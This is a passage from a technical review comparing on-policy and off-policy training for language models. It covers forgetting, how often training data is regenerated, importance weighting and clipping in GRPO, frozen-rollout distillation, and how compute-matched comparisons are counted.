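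Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations. The student writes a response, and a slowly updated copy of the student, which has seen the correct demonstration, scores each token. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the change on the new task and the change on earlier ones. When the new task was science questions, SFT gained 34.6 points on it and lost 1.4 on earlier tasks, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. When the new task was questions from the US bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

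The bar-exam result shows that tuning didn't remove every advantage of on-policy training. With losses on earlier tasks limited to 3 points, SDFT's best gain on the bar exam was 18.5 points and SFT's was 7.3. SDFT also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates, which helps when a developer can't run a large search. But choosing settings by new-task accuracy alone could cause unnecessary forgetting with either method.

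Most of the loss appeared on tests that require a written answer, such as code and maths. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge changed much less. Some of what these studies count as forgetting may therefore be trouble producing a suitable answer rather than loss of knowledge.

### What could reconcile the studies

The studies disagree less than their main conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. The table compares them. "Target" means what the loss pushes the model towards at each position.

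| Study | On-policy arm | Off-policy arm | Does the target change too? | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, REINFORCE, Iterative-SFT | text from a 70B model or the initial model | yes | one per model size, with one lower-rate check |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce | text from outside sources | yes | a range for each method |
| Piskorz and colleagues | student rollouts | teacher rollouts | no | two, with more on Countdown |
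| Joshi and colleagues | SDFT | demonstrations | yes | a range, chosen for gain and retention |

The most important difference may be in the targets. In reinforcement learning and Iterative-SFT, the model learns to produce its own text, so on-policy data keeps the target close to the current model. The argument in *RL's Razor* depends on this. In distillation, the target is the teacher's distribution no matter which model generates the rollout. Using student rollouts changes the positions at which the student is trained to match that distribution, but doesn't bring the distribution closer to the student's own. The distillation results are therefore good evidence that training on states the model itself visits does not by itself prevent forgetting, but they leave open whether training on its own filtered text does.

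Learning rates explain another part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained their small models at twice the $5\times10^{-5}$ rate at which Piskorz and colleagues found heavy forgetting with every kind of data. Yet those small models forgot almost nothing when trained with GRPO. Reinforcement learning may change a model less than SFT does at a given rate, which would make it safer at rates where SFT does damage. That would also fit the finding that SDFT tolerated a wider range of rates.

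*RL's Razor* tested a range of learning rates and batch sizes and still found SFT worse, so its result is harder to attribute to poor tuning. Its lowest SFT learning rate was $10^{-5}$, though, and it may have missed better settings below that. Its SFT responses for maths and science also came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, which probably write very differently from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT has to change a model more to match responses unlike its own, which gives the model more opportunity to forget. The distillation experiments, by contrast, paired each student with a teacher from the same model family.

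There is strong evidence that SFT can cause far less forgetting than the earlier comparisons suggested, and that poorly chosen learning rates account for much of the reported gap. There is weaker evidence that on-policy methods are less sensitive to the learning rate. On-policy data is not necessary for good retention, since carefully tuned SFT and SFT on ideal labels both achieve it without such data.

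### The yoked control

None of these experiments separates the content of the data from the learner's influence over it, but an older design in psychology does. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement. Only that kitten developed normal visually guided behaviour. The other kitten was a *yoked control*, a second learner that receives exactly what the first one receives but has no influence over it.

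Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) applied the design to game-playing networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active network played Atari games and learned from its experience. A passive network with the same architecture but different random starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active network.

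The networks estimated the value of every possible action and took the one with the highest estimate. If an active network overrates an action it seldom takes, it soon takes that action, and the poor result lowers the estimate. A passive network can overrate the same action indefinitely, because its partner chooses the actions and does not share the high estimate. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

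Further tests ruled out simpler explanations. Giving the passive network the same learning targets as the active one closed only a small part of the gap, and more updates on the same data made the passive network worse. In a harsher test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy on the data the original generated. The copy deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. When 10 to 20% of a passive network's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

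This may not carry over to language models, because SFT doesn't choose actions by comparing value estimates and so has no direct equivalent of an untested action whose value is overestimated. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that when the passive network learned to match the active network's outputs, the gap between the two shrank greatly and in some games closed.

The closest test in language models is in an appendix to *Retaining by Doing*, where Chen and colleagues recorded the responses a model generated during a GRPO run and then used them for SFT. The SFT model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. A model therefore seems able to get most of the benefit from the recorded responses without having influenced their content, though someone still has to run GRPO once to produce them.

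The active model learned by GRPO and the passive one by SFT, so this was not a full yoked control. But if both used GRPO, two copies that started with the same weights and applied the same updates to the same batches would remain identical, leaving no difference to measure. The passive copy has to differ, for example by starting from another checkpoint, so that its behaviour can diverge from that in the recorded data.

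## Experiments on how often the data must be regenerated

Experiments can vary the number of updates between data refreshes, from one update to the whole of training. If every update needs data from the current model, results should worsen steadily as this interval grows. But if the main problem is never replacing the first dataset, a few refreshes should be enough.

### The two ends of the scale

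In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two extremes for preference tuning. The offline arm trained on a fixed set of labelled response pairs. In the online arm, the current policy generated two new responses per prompt, and a preference model trained on the same fixed pairs chose the better one, so both arms drew on the same preference labels. Both also used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between the two responses towards a fixed value. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges.

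Training too long against an imperfect reward makes responses worse, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Across four datasets, online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak win rate. It did so with a single configuration, even though offline training had the advantage of a search over learning rates and other settings.

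They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers a wider range of responses | Train offline on everything the online run generated, in random order | Little improvement on most datasets |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
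| Preference models judge pairs better than policies do | Compare how well policies judge pairs with how well they write | They do judge better, but judging accuracy didn't predict writing quality |
| The contrastive loss is at fault | Use SFT on the better response of each pair | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

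Data close to the starting policy did help offline training. Pairs in which the starting policy wrote at least one response worked better than pairs from two later checkpoints, even though the later checkpoints wrote better responses.

In the first test, replaying the online data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Shuffling means that updates use data from older or newer policies than they did in the original run. With complete shuffling over 4,000 updates, the gap averages about 1,300 updates. Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm but a lot did, so the data only had to be roughly on-policy.

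The result also depended on the loss. With SFT on the better responses, training on the shuffled data nearly matched the online run, so which responses the model trained on mattered more than their order.

### DPO at intervals in between

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested several settings between offline and fully online training. A copy of the model generates the responses and receives the current weights of the model in training every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s=1$ and offline when $s=\infty$, because the copy then never changes. The paper's term for the settings in between is semi-online.

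All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one. Runs skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all wrong. For chat, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and each pair combined the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. GRPO ran only with $s=1$.

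The maths results, in percent correct, were:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing every update. The differences among the refreshed runs are small compared with the standard errors, which are over 1 point on Math500 and around 5 on AMC23.

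For chat, two judge models scored the responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
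| DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and online training is much larger here. Regenerating the data every 10 updates closes most of the gap in three columns but only about 40% of it in the last. An interval of 100 updates made chat training unstable, at least with the settings used. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and went through them all about every 32 updates, so an interval of 100 covers about three passes. The maths runs had about 260,000 problems available, which may be why they stayed stable at the longer interval.

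In some runs, the developers refreshed DPO's reference model along with the generator, so those runs differed from offline DPO in both their data and their reference model. This matters for the comparison because, in online maths training, keeping the reference fixed increased the risk that responses would become very short and less accurate.

Refreshing also had side effects. In maths, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell sharply in every refreshed run. It did not appear to fall in the offline run, but it was measured there on text from the original model, so a fall may have been missed. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length.

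### When another model writes the frozen data

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO in seven European languages, comparing fixed data from the initial model with fixed data from a different one. In the first version, EuroLLM wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Each DPO pair combined the highest-scoring response with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. In the second version, a 3-billion-parameter Aya model wrote the responses.

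When EuroLLM trained on all the languages together, DPO raised its average benchmark score by 0.4 points with its own responses and by 0.2 with Aya's. The difference between the two sources is small in these averages, although the study describes it as sharp. The source mattered far more for SFT on the best response to each prompt. The average didn't change with EuroLLM's own responses but fell by 6.8 points with Aya's.

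Two features of the design limit what this shows. Aya is a weaker model, so the swap lowered the data's quality as well as changing its source. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times that of the DPO runs, which may explain some of their greater sensitivity.

The team also tried online DPO, on Danish only. The offline version gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The team suggests that online training amplified the reward model's biases. But the chat runs in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also used a separate reward model, and they improved a great deal when the data was refreshed. The Danish test used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64 and measured mostly structured tasks, and either difference could explain the result. The team calls the finding suggestive.

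### How reinforcement learning uses old rollouts

Unlike DPO's loss, the policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the data, then for any function $f$ of the next token

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[f(a)]=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho\,f(a)],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

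For example, if the old policy chose a token 20% of the time and the current one would choose it 30% of the time, each occurrence counts 1.5 times as much.

The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. With such weights, a few responses would dominate the update. PPO and GRPO avoid this by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for how likely the token is in its state, but not for how likely the current policy is to reach that state.

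*Clipping* then limits how far a batch can move the policy. Let $A$ be the advantage, which is positive for responses that scored above their group's average and negative for those below it. The objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In both cases, the policy has already moved far enough in the intended direction.

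Clipping works well when refreshes are frequent, because each refresh resets the ratios to 1. It limits learning when refreshes are few. If only a token's own advantage changes its probability, clipping lets that probability grow by a factor of about 1.2 per refresh, so it can roughly double over four.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested GRPO with far fewer rounds of rollout generation. Standard GRPO in their experiments made four updates per batch of rollouts, so 4,096 updates required 1,024 rounds. They cut this to four rounds, each followed by 1,024 updates. With the usual clipping range, accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored the early gains, but training later collapsed.

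Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. With the lower limit at 0, training can keep making the tokens in a bad response less likely long after the model has stopped producing them. They looked for tokens whose ratio had fallen to a tiny value, such as 0.0001. Removing only those tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens with moderate ratios that came after them did. The later tokens still produced large updates because token-level ratios don't correct for the text leading up to each token, which in this case the current policy would almost never write.

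Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range and drops any below-average response that contains such a token. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 4,096 updates.

| Rounds of generation | Standard GRPO | μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 47.3 | – |
| 8 | – | 47.3 |
| 4 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| 2 | – | 46.1 |
| 1 | – | 45.7 |

Every run in the table used the same number of rollouts, so adding rounds made the rollouts fresher without adding more of them. With four rounds, switching from standard GRPO to μ-GRPO added 6.2 points. Going from one round to four with μ-GRPO added only 2.3. μ-GRPO with one round, where every rollout came from the initial model, still beat standard GRPO with four.

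Across five models, standard GRPO scored an average of 5.8 points lower when it generated rollouts in four rounds instead of the usual 1,024. μ-GRPO matched or slightly exceeded the 1,024-round version on four of the models but fell 2.1 points short on Qwen3-8B-Base. M2PO, another method for stale data, came within 0.2 points of the 1,024-round version on that model, so the old rollouts probably didn't cause μ-GRPO's shortfall. On programming problems, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 39.3% with standard GRPO and to 38.6% with μ-GRPO.

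The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same tests that the table reports. This can hide a collapse late in training, and it makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

### Precomputing the teacher's scores

On-policy distillation normally needs the teacher throughout training, because the student keeps writing new text. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, froze both the text and the teacher's scores. They first trained the student by SFT on the teacher's responses. The resulting model, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, wrote one response to each prompt, and the teacher $q$ recorded the probability of every token. Training then followed the direction

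$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log q(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

treating the difference in parentheses as a fixed weight at each update. The teacher's term never changes, so a computer can store it. The student's term is recomputed as the student changes.

Wu and colleagues found that distillation on frozen rollouts matches live distillation only under *teacher consistency*, meaning that the same model writes the SFT data and scores the rollouts. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter student, switching to a different scoring teacher lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.8 points with frozen rollouts and 3.7 with live ones. A student trained on the scoring teacher's own text probably changes less during distillation, so its old rollouts stay representative for longer.

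They also prove a bound on the difference between the frozen and live gradients. It is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_\theta\parallel\pi_{\theta_0})},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\bigg[\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\bigg]-1.$$

$\chi^2$ is zero at the first update and grows as the student moves away from the model that generated the rollouts. Because it depends on whole responses, small changes per token compound. If each token contributes a factor of 1.001 to the squared ratio, $\chi^2$ is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use for long reasoning, and the evidence that frozen rollouts work there comes from experiments.

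In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a harder task, in which the student answers questions by running several searches and reading the results. The table gives Wu and colleagues' average accuracy for maths and code, and Sun and colleagues' average F1 for search. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task and student | After SFT | Live distillation | Lightning OPD |
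|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B | 47.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Code, 4B | 32.6 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 8B | 50.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Code, 8B | 40.8 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Search, 4B, MiroThinker teacher | 47.8 | 49.6 | 44.5 |
| Search, 4B, Qwen3-32B teacher | 45.2 | 48.4 | 42.1 |

In search, Lightning OPD left the student worse than before distillation, even though the same teacher wrote the SFT data and scored the rollouts. Teacher consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that distillation improves the student.

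Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to how little information the stored scores contain. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the teacher gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, and the recorded rollout contains the first. Training on the stored score lowers the first token's probability to 50%, but doesn't determine how the other two tokens share the freed 30 points. A student that ends up at 50%, 25% and 25% matches the stored score exactly. With fresh rollouts, the student would sometimes write the second or third token, and the teacher's score for that token would correct its probability.

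The measurements fit this account. On search, Lightning OPD flattened the student's predictions and moved them further from the teacher's, while live distillation brought them closer. The teacher's predictions also differed more from the recorded tokens in search than in maths, so there was more probability to move. The theory shows that the flattened solution is possible, but not that training moved toward it.

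The fix kept the rollouts frozen but stored the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens at selected positions. It also changed the loss to forward KL towards a blend of the teacher and the SFT model. Average F1 rose to 50.5 with the MiroThinker teacher and 49.5 with Qwen3-32B, both slightly above live distillation. At least in this task, fresh rollouts seem to have helped mainly by providing the teacher's probabilities for other tokens, which the frozen dataset could have included from the start.

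### SFT on a model's own samples

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses to a broad set of chat prompts, with no filter or reward. The model's instruction-following score on IF-eval fell at every practical learning rate, even though the data came from exactly the distribution the model already had and so contained nothing new to learn.

The proposed explanation starts from the average gradient, which is zero at first because

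$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Any finite batch differs slightly from the distribution it was sampled from, so its gradient isn't zero and the update changes the model. The rest of the dataset is then off-policy, because it was generated by the model before the update. Thinking Machines suggest that errors then accumulate as they do in ordinary off-policy training.

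The first half of this explanation follows from the mathematics, but the second half is less certain. The expected SFT loss is lowest at the original model's distribution, so data from that model should also pull the changed model back toward it. This may be why the decline eventually stopped when the learning rate decreased over training, although the score didn't recover.

Regenerating the data more often wouldn't prevent the drift that occurs without selection, because data from the current model wouldn't pull the model back towards its original state.

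On-policy distillation from a fixed copy of the original model avoids the problem for a different reason. When the student matches the teacher, the difference between their log-probabilities is zero for every token, so every sample gives a zero update, whereas in SFT only the average update is zero. The fixed teacher provides this stability, and the fresh rollouts let the teacher correct the student in the states the student now reaches.

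In a related experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, and its IF-eval score fell from 85% to 45%. When the model's own chat responses made up 30% of the training data, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised it to 83%.

### The shape of the curve

For DPO, most of the benefit comes from the first refreshes. In the chat experiment, refreshing the data every 10 updates closed 87% of the gap between offline and fully online training, averaged over the four columns. In maths, refreshing every 100 updates closed essentially all of the gap. There are no results for refresh intervals between 100 updates and the whole of training, so the smallest useful number of refreshes is unknown.

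For GRPO, the effect of regenerating data less often depends on the objective. Long intervals between regenerations lower the score by several points with standard clipping. With wider clipping and unsafe responses removed, the score stays nearly the same down to about four rounds of generation and drops slightly with fewer.

Distillation needed no refreshes in maths and code when the same teacher wrote the SFT data and scored the rollouts. In search, it needed either fresh rollouts or more detailed scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one refresh per epoch was enough for SFT on filtered responses. Infrequent refreshes also worked for selecting training documents. In *PolicyLong*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the current model repeat the selection in four stages, which gave better results on long texts than selecting once.

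These intervals don't transfer directly from one experiment to another, because the number of updates is only a rough measure of how outdated the data is. A hundred updates at a high learning rate can change a model more than a thousand at a low one. The divergence between the current model and the one that generated the data would be a better measure, but none of these studies varied it directly.

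The curves also describe accuracy and win rates, which may not reveal differences in behaviour. In the odds model, a favoured habit becomes more common with every refresh. If the habit has little effect on accuracy, two refresh schedules could produce models that get the same test scores but behave very differently.

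## Comparisons at equal compute

Researchers often describe a comparison as having "matched compute". But training uses several resources, and matching one usually leaves the others unequal.

| Resource matched | What the match ignores | Design it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | the work of generating and scoring responses | refreshed data |
| Trained tokens, counting repeats | the same work | refreshed data |
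| Generated tokens | repeated training on the same text | frozen data |
| FLOPs (arithmetic operations) | how fast hardware performs them | depends on who pays for the dataset |
| GPU-hours | differences in software quality | usually frozen data, because generation is slow |
| Teacher queries | the student's own compute | frozen data, because one set of answers serves many epochs |
| Verifier calls | everything except grading | frozen data, because each response needs grading once |
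| Tuning effort | the cost of each run | whichever design works at its default settings |

Compute comparisons can differ depending on whether they use FLOPs or GPU-hours, because a model generates one token at a time but can score or train on all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Generation therefore takes more GPU time than scoring or training for the same number of operations.

Methods compared at "matched compute" can also differ in other ways. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared methods for training software agents under what they call a matched compute budget, but they actually matched the number of "effective samples". Their SFT arm had a higher peak learning rate than the others and kept only trajectories that passed the tests, 684 from 2,338 tasks. The arms with fresh rollouts kept any trajectory that submitted a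 valid patch. With a 4-billion-parameter student, SFT solved 22.9% of the test tasks, on-policy distillation 23.4% and the DAgger variant 27.3%. The DAgger variant looks like a good recipe, but its advantage could come from several of these differences. Its teacher also took at least 60% of the turns on average in every round, so most of its data did not come from the student.

### What each design costs

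A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs to read or write a token and about $6N$ to train on one. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule to count $8N$ FLOPs per token for a fresh rollout and $6N$ for a ready-made expert response.

Let the student have $N_s$ parameters and the teacher $N_t$. Suppose a frozen dataset contains $D$ tokens, $M$ models share it, and each trains on it for $E$ epochs. The cost per model is

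$$C_{\text{teacher data}}=\frac{2N_tD}{M}+6N_sED,\qquad C_{\text{self-generated}}=\frac{2N_sD}{M}+6N_sED.$$

If a filter keeps only a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens, the first term of each formula is divided by $f$. In the software-agent experiment, the teacher produced about 3.4 trajectories for every one that SFT used.

A model that trains once on each of $T$ fresh tokens costs

$$C_{\text{refreshed}}=8N_sT,\qquad C_{\text{on-policy distillation}}=(8N_s+2N_t)\,T.$$

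$M$ doesn't appear here because each model has to generate its own data. The refresh interval doesn't appear either, because generating the same number of rollouts in fewer, larger rounds, as in the μ-GRPO experiments, doesn't reduce the FLOPs.

In an invented example, a 1-billion-parameter student learns from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student reaches a given score after either four epochs on 100 million tokens of teacher text or on-policy distillation on 150 million tokens of text it generated itself.

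| Measure | Frozen teacher data | On-policy distillation | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens | 400 million | 150 million | on-policy |
| Generated tokens | 100 million | 150 million | frozen |
| FLOPs, one model | $4.0\times10^{18}$ | $3.6\times10^{18}$ | on-policy |
| FLOPs per model, five models | $2.7\times10^{18}$ | $3.6\times10^{18}$ | frozen |

The ranking by FLOPs flips as soon as a second model uses the dataset.

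*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared training on student rollouts with training on teacher text when distilling a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one, using reverse KL and responses of up to 128 tokens. After 1,000 updates, the student scored 42.7% on MATH500 with its own rollouts and 41.3% with teacher text. But each update took 84.0 trillion FLOPs with student rollouts and 23.2 trillion with teacher text. At equal FLOPs, the student trained on teacher text scored higher.

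The figure of 23.2 trillion FLOPs applies only if the teacher's probabilities are already stored. Adding the teacher's pass over the text, which takes 53.1 trillion FLOPs, raises the total to 76.3 trillion and nearly closes the gap. At two bytes per number, storing the full distribution over the 151,936-token vocabulary takes about 39 megabytes for a 128-token response and 1.2 gigabytes for a 4,096-token one. The equal-FLOPs comparison covered only the short-response setting. With responses of up to 4,096 tokens, student rollouts were 3.6 points better on average after the same number of updates, so the extra compute may be worthwhile there.

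Two arms with the same number of updates sometimes use nearly the same number of FLOPs. In the Llama experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher had about eight times as many parameters as the student and generated new text throughout training in the off-policy arm. By the formulas above, each trained token took about $22N_s$ FLOPs in that arm and $24N_s$ in the on-policy arm. The similar accuracy they found therefore didn't come from giving either arm much more compute.

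### The Thinking Machines figures

Thinking Machines published the best-known compute comparison in October 2025. It started from Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts, which scored 60% on AIME'24. The company compared the compute needed to raise the score to 70% by further SFT and by on-policy distillation, which took about 150 updates.

| Training | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
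| SFT on the first 400,000 prompts | $8.5\times10^{20}$ | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | $1.23\times10^{21}$ |
| Further SFT, extrapolated to 2 million prompts | $3.4\times10^{21}$ | $1.5\times10^{21}$ | $4.9\times10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation from 400,000 prompts | $8.4\times10^{19}$ | $8.2\times10^{19}$ | $1.66\times10^{20}$ |

The published savings of 9 and 30 times depend on whether the teacher's text already exists:

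$$\frac{1.5\times10^{21}}{1.66\times10^{20}}\approx9,\qquad \frac{4.9\times10^{21}}{1.66\times10^{20}}\approx30.$$

Thinking Machines also estimate a reduction of about 18 times in GPU-hours, because the teacher can score tokens in parallel. The ratio of student FLOPs alone, $1.5\times10^{21}$ to $8.2\times10^{19}$, is also about 18, so the estimate in effect excludes the teacher's scoring.

Nobody ran the SFT arm to 70%. The company extrapolated from a trend in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and it acknowledges that the trend might stall. A slope 20% steeper would lower the estimate of 9 to about 6.5, and a slope 20% shallower would raise it to about 15. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain equals three more problems solved.

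The row for further SFT also appears to cover only the extra 1.6 million prompts, since both of its figures are about four times those for the first 400,000. That is fair for a developer who already has the 60% checkpoint. A developer starting from the base model must also train on the first 400,000 prompts on either route, which brings the total to about $6.1\times10^{21}$ FLOPs for SFT alone and $1.4\times10^{21}$ for SFT followed by distillation. SFT alone then uses 4.4 times as much compute, or 3.4 times if the compute for generating the teacher's text is excluded.

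The two arms also had different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT responses, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's rollouts. Thinking Machines nevertheless calculated distillation's compute as if its teacher had 32 billion parameters, which overstates the compute it used. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Tinker, a training service that supports the method, but it also published the recipe for others to try.

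*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) found a gap of similar size with a Llama student and a Qwen3-8B teacher. Reaching the same AIME accuracy took $1.17\times10^{21}$ FLOPs with SFT and $4.8\times10^{19}$ with on-policy distillation, a ratio of 24. Excluding the compute used to generate the teacher's text reduces the ratio to 12.

### The Qwen3 figures and the cost of the teacher

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on teacher text, which scored 55.0% on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Both methods train on fresh rollouts, so the roughly tenfold difference in GPU-hours comes from having a teacher score every token. The comparison therefore can't show whether fresh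 rollouts are better than a fixed set of trajectories.

The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which can be much more than distillation takes. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training the teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours and training the student about 57. The total for one student is therefore about 1,300 GPU-hours, though a developer can spread the teacher's compute across many students by distilling it into each of them.

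Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and distillation at equal FLOPs in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. They counted $10N_s$ FLOPs per token for GRPO, because their software processes each response once more before the update, and $10N_s+2N_t$ for distillation. With a student of $N_s$ = 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of $N_t$ = 32 billion, distillation takes almost five times as much compute per token.

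GRPO generally outperformed distillation from ready-made Qwen3 teachers. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% after $6\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after $4.6\times10^{19}$. GRPO also did better on training problems that the student almost never solved and the teacher usually did, where one would expect a teacher to help most. Distillation did better on maths when it used one response per prompt instead of eight, but this advantage disappeared on code and on mixed tasks. Some earlier comparisons had used eight responses for GRPO and one for distillation, so part of the compute savings they reported may come from that setting.

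Distillation did much better when the teacher was the student's own GRPO checkpoint. GRPO needed $1.01\times10^{19}$ FLOPs to reach 33.9% on maths, and distilling the result back into the starting model took $2\times10^{17}$, about a fiftieth as much. But the GRPO run has to come first, and it already produces a model with that score. Distillation reduces total compute when a developer combines several specialists into one model. Training separate maths and code specialists and distilling both into one student took 42% fewer FLOPs than training one model with GRPO on both subjects to the same performance.

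It isn't clear why Liu and colleagues and the Qwen team reached different conclusions. Their students' different starting scores may explain part of it. Most of Liu and colleagues' students were base models that started far below Qwen's student, and early gains from reinforcement learning often take little compute. But GRPO still did better on one of their students that had already trained on teacher text and started at 47.1% on AIME'24, not far below the 55.0% of Qwen's student.

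### When on-policy distillation fails

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, separately distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The first teacher was a copy of the student after reinforcement learning, and the student closed over 80% of the gap to it. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than the first, but the student didn't improve when distilled from it.

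One proposal is that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher reasons in a similar way to the student and has learned something that the student's own training didn't cover. When the reasoning styles differed, SFT on 200,000 teacher responses before distillation helped. The on-policy recipe then includes a fixed dataset, so an equal-compute comparison should count the compute that dataset requires.

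Long responses cause a further problem. Li and colleagues tried maximum lengths from 500 to 15,000 tokens and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. At 10,000 and above, training became unstable late in the run, starting with the last tokens of each response. When they had the teacher take over an unfinished response after 1,000 student tokens, its continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Scoring a late token takes at least as much compute as scoring an early one, even though the teacher's advantage is smaller there.

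Distillation can also make responses longer. Liu and colleagues found that external teachers pushed the student's responses up to the length limit, so each update took more compute as training went on. A comparison at equal numbers of updates would not account for this extra compute.

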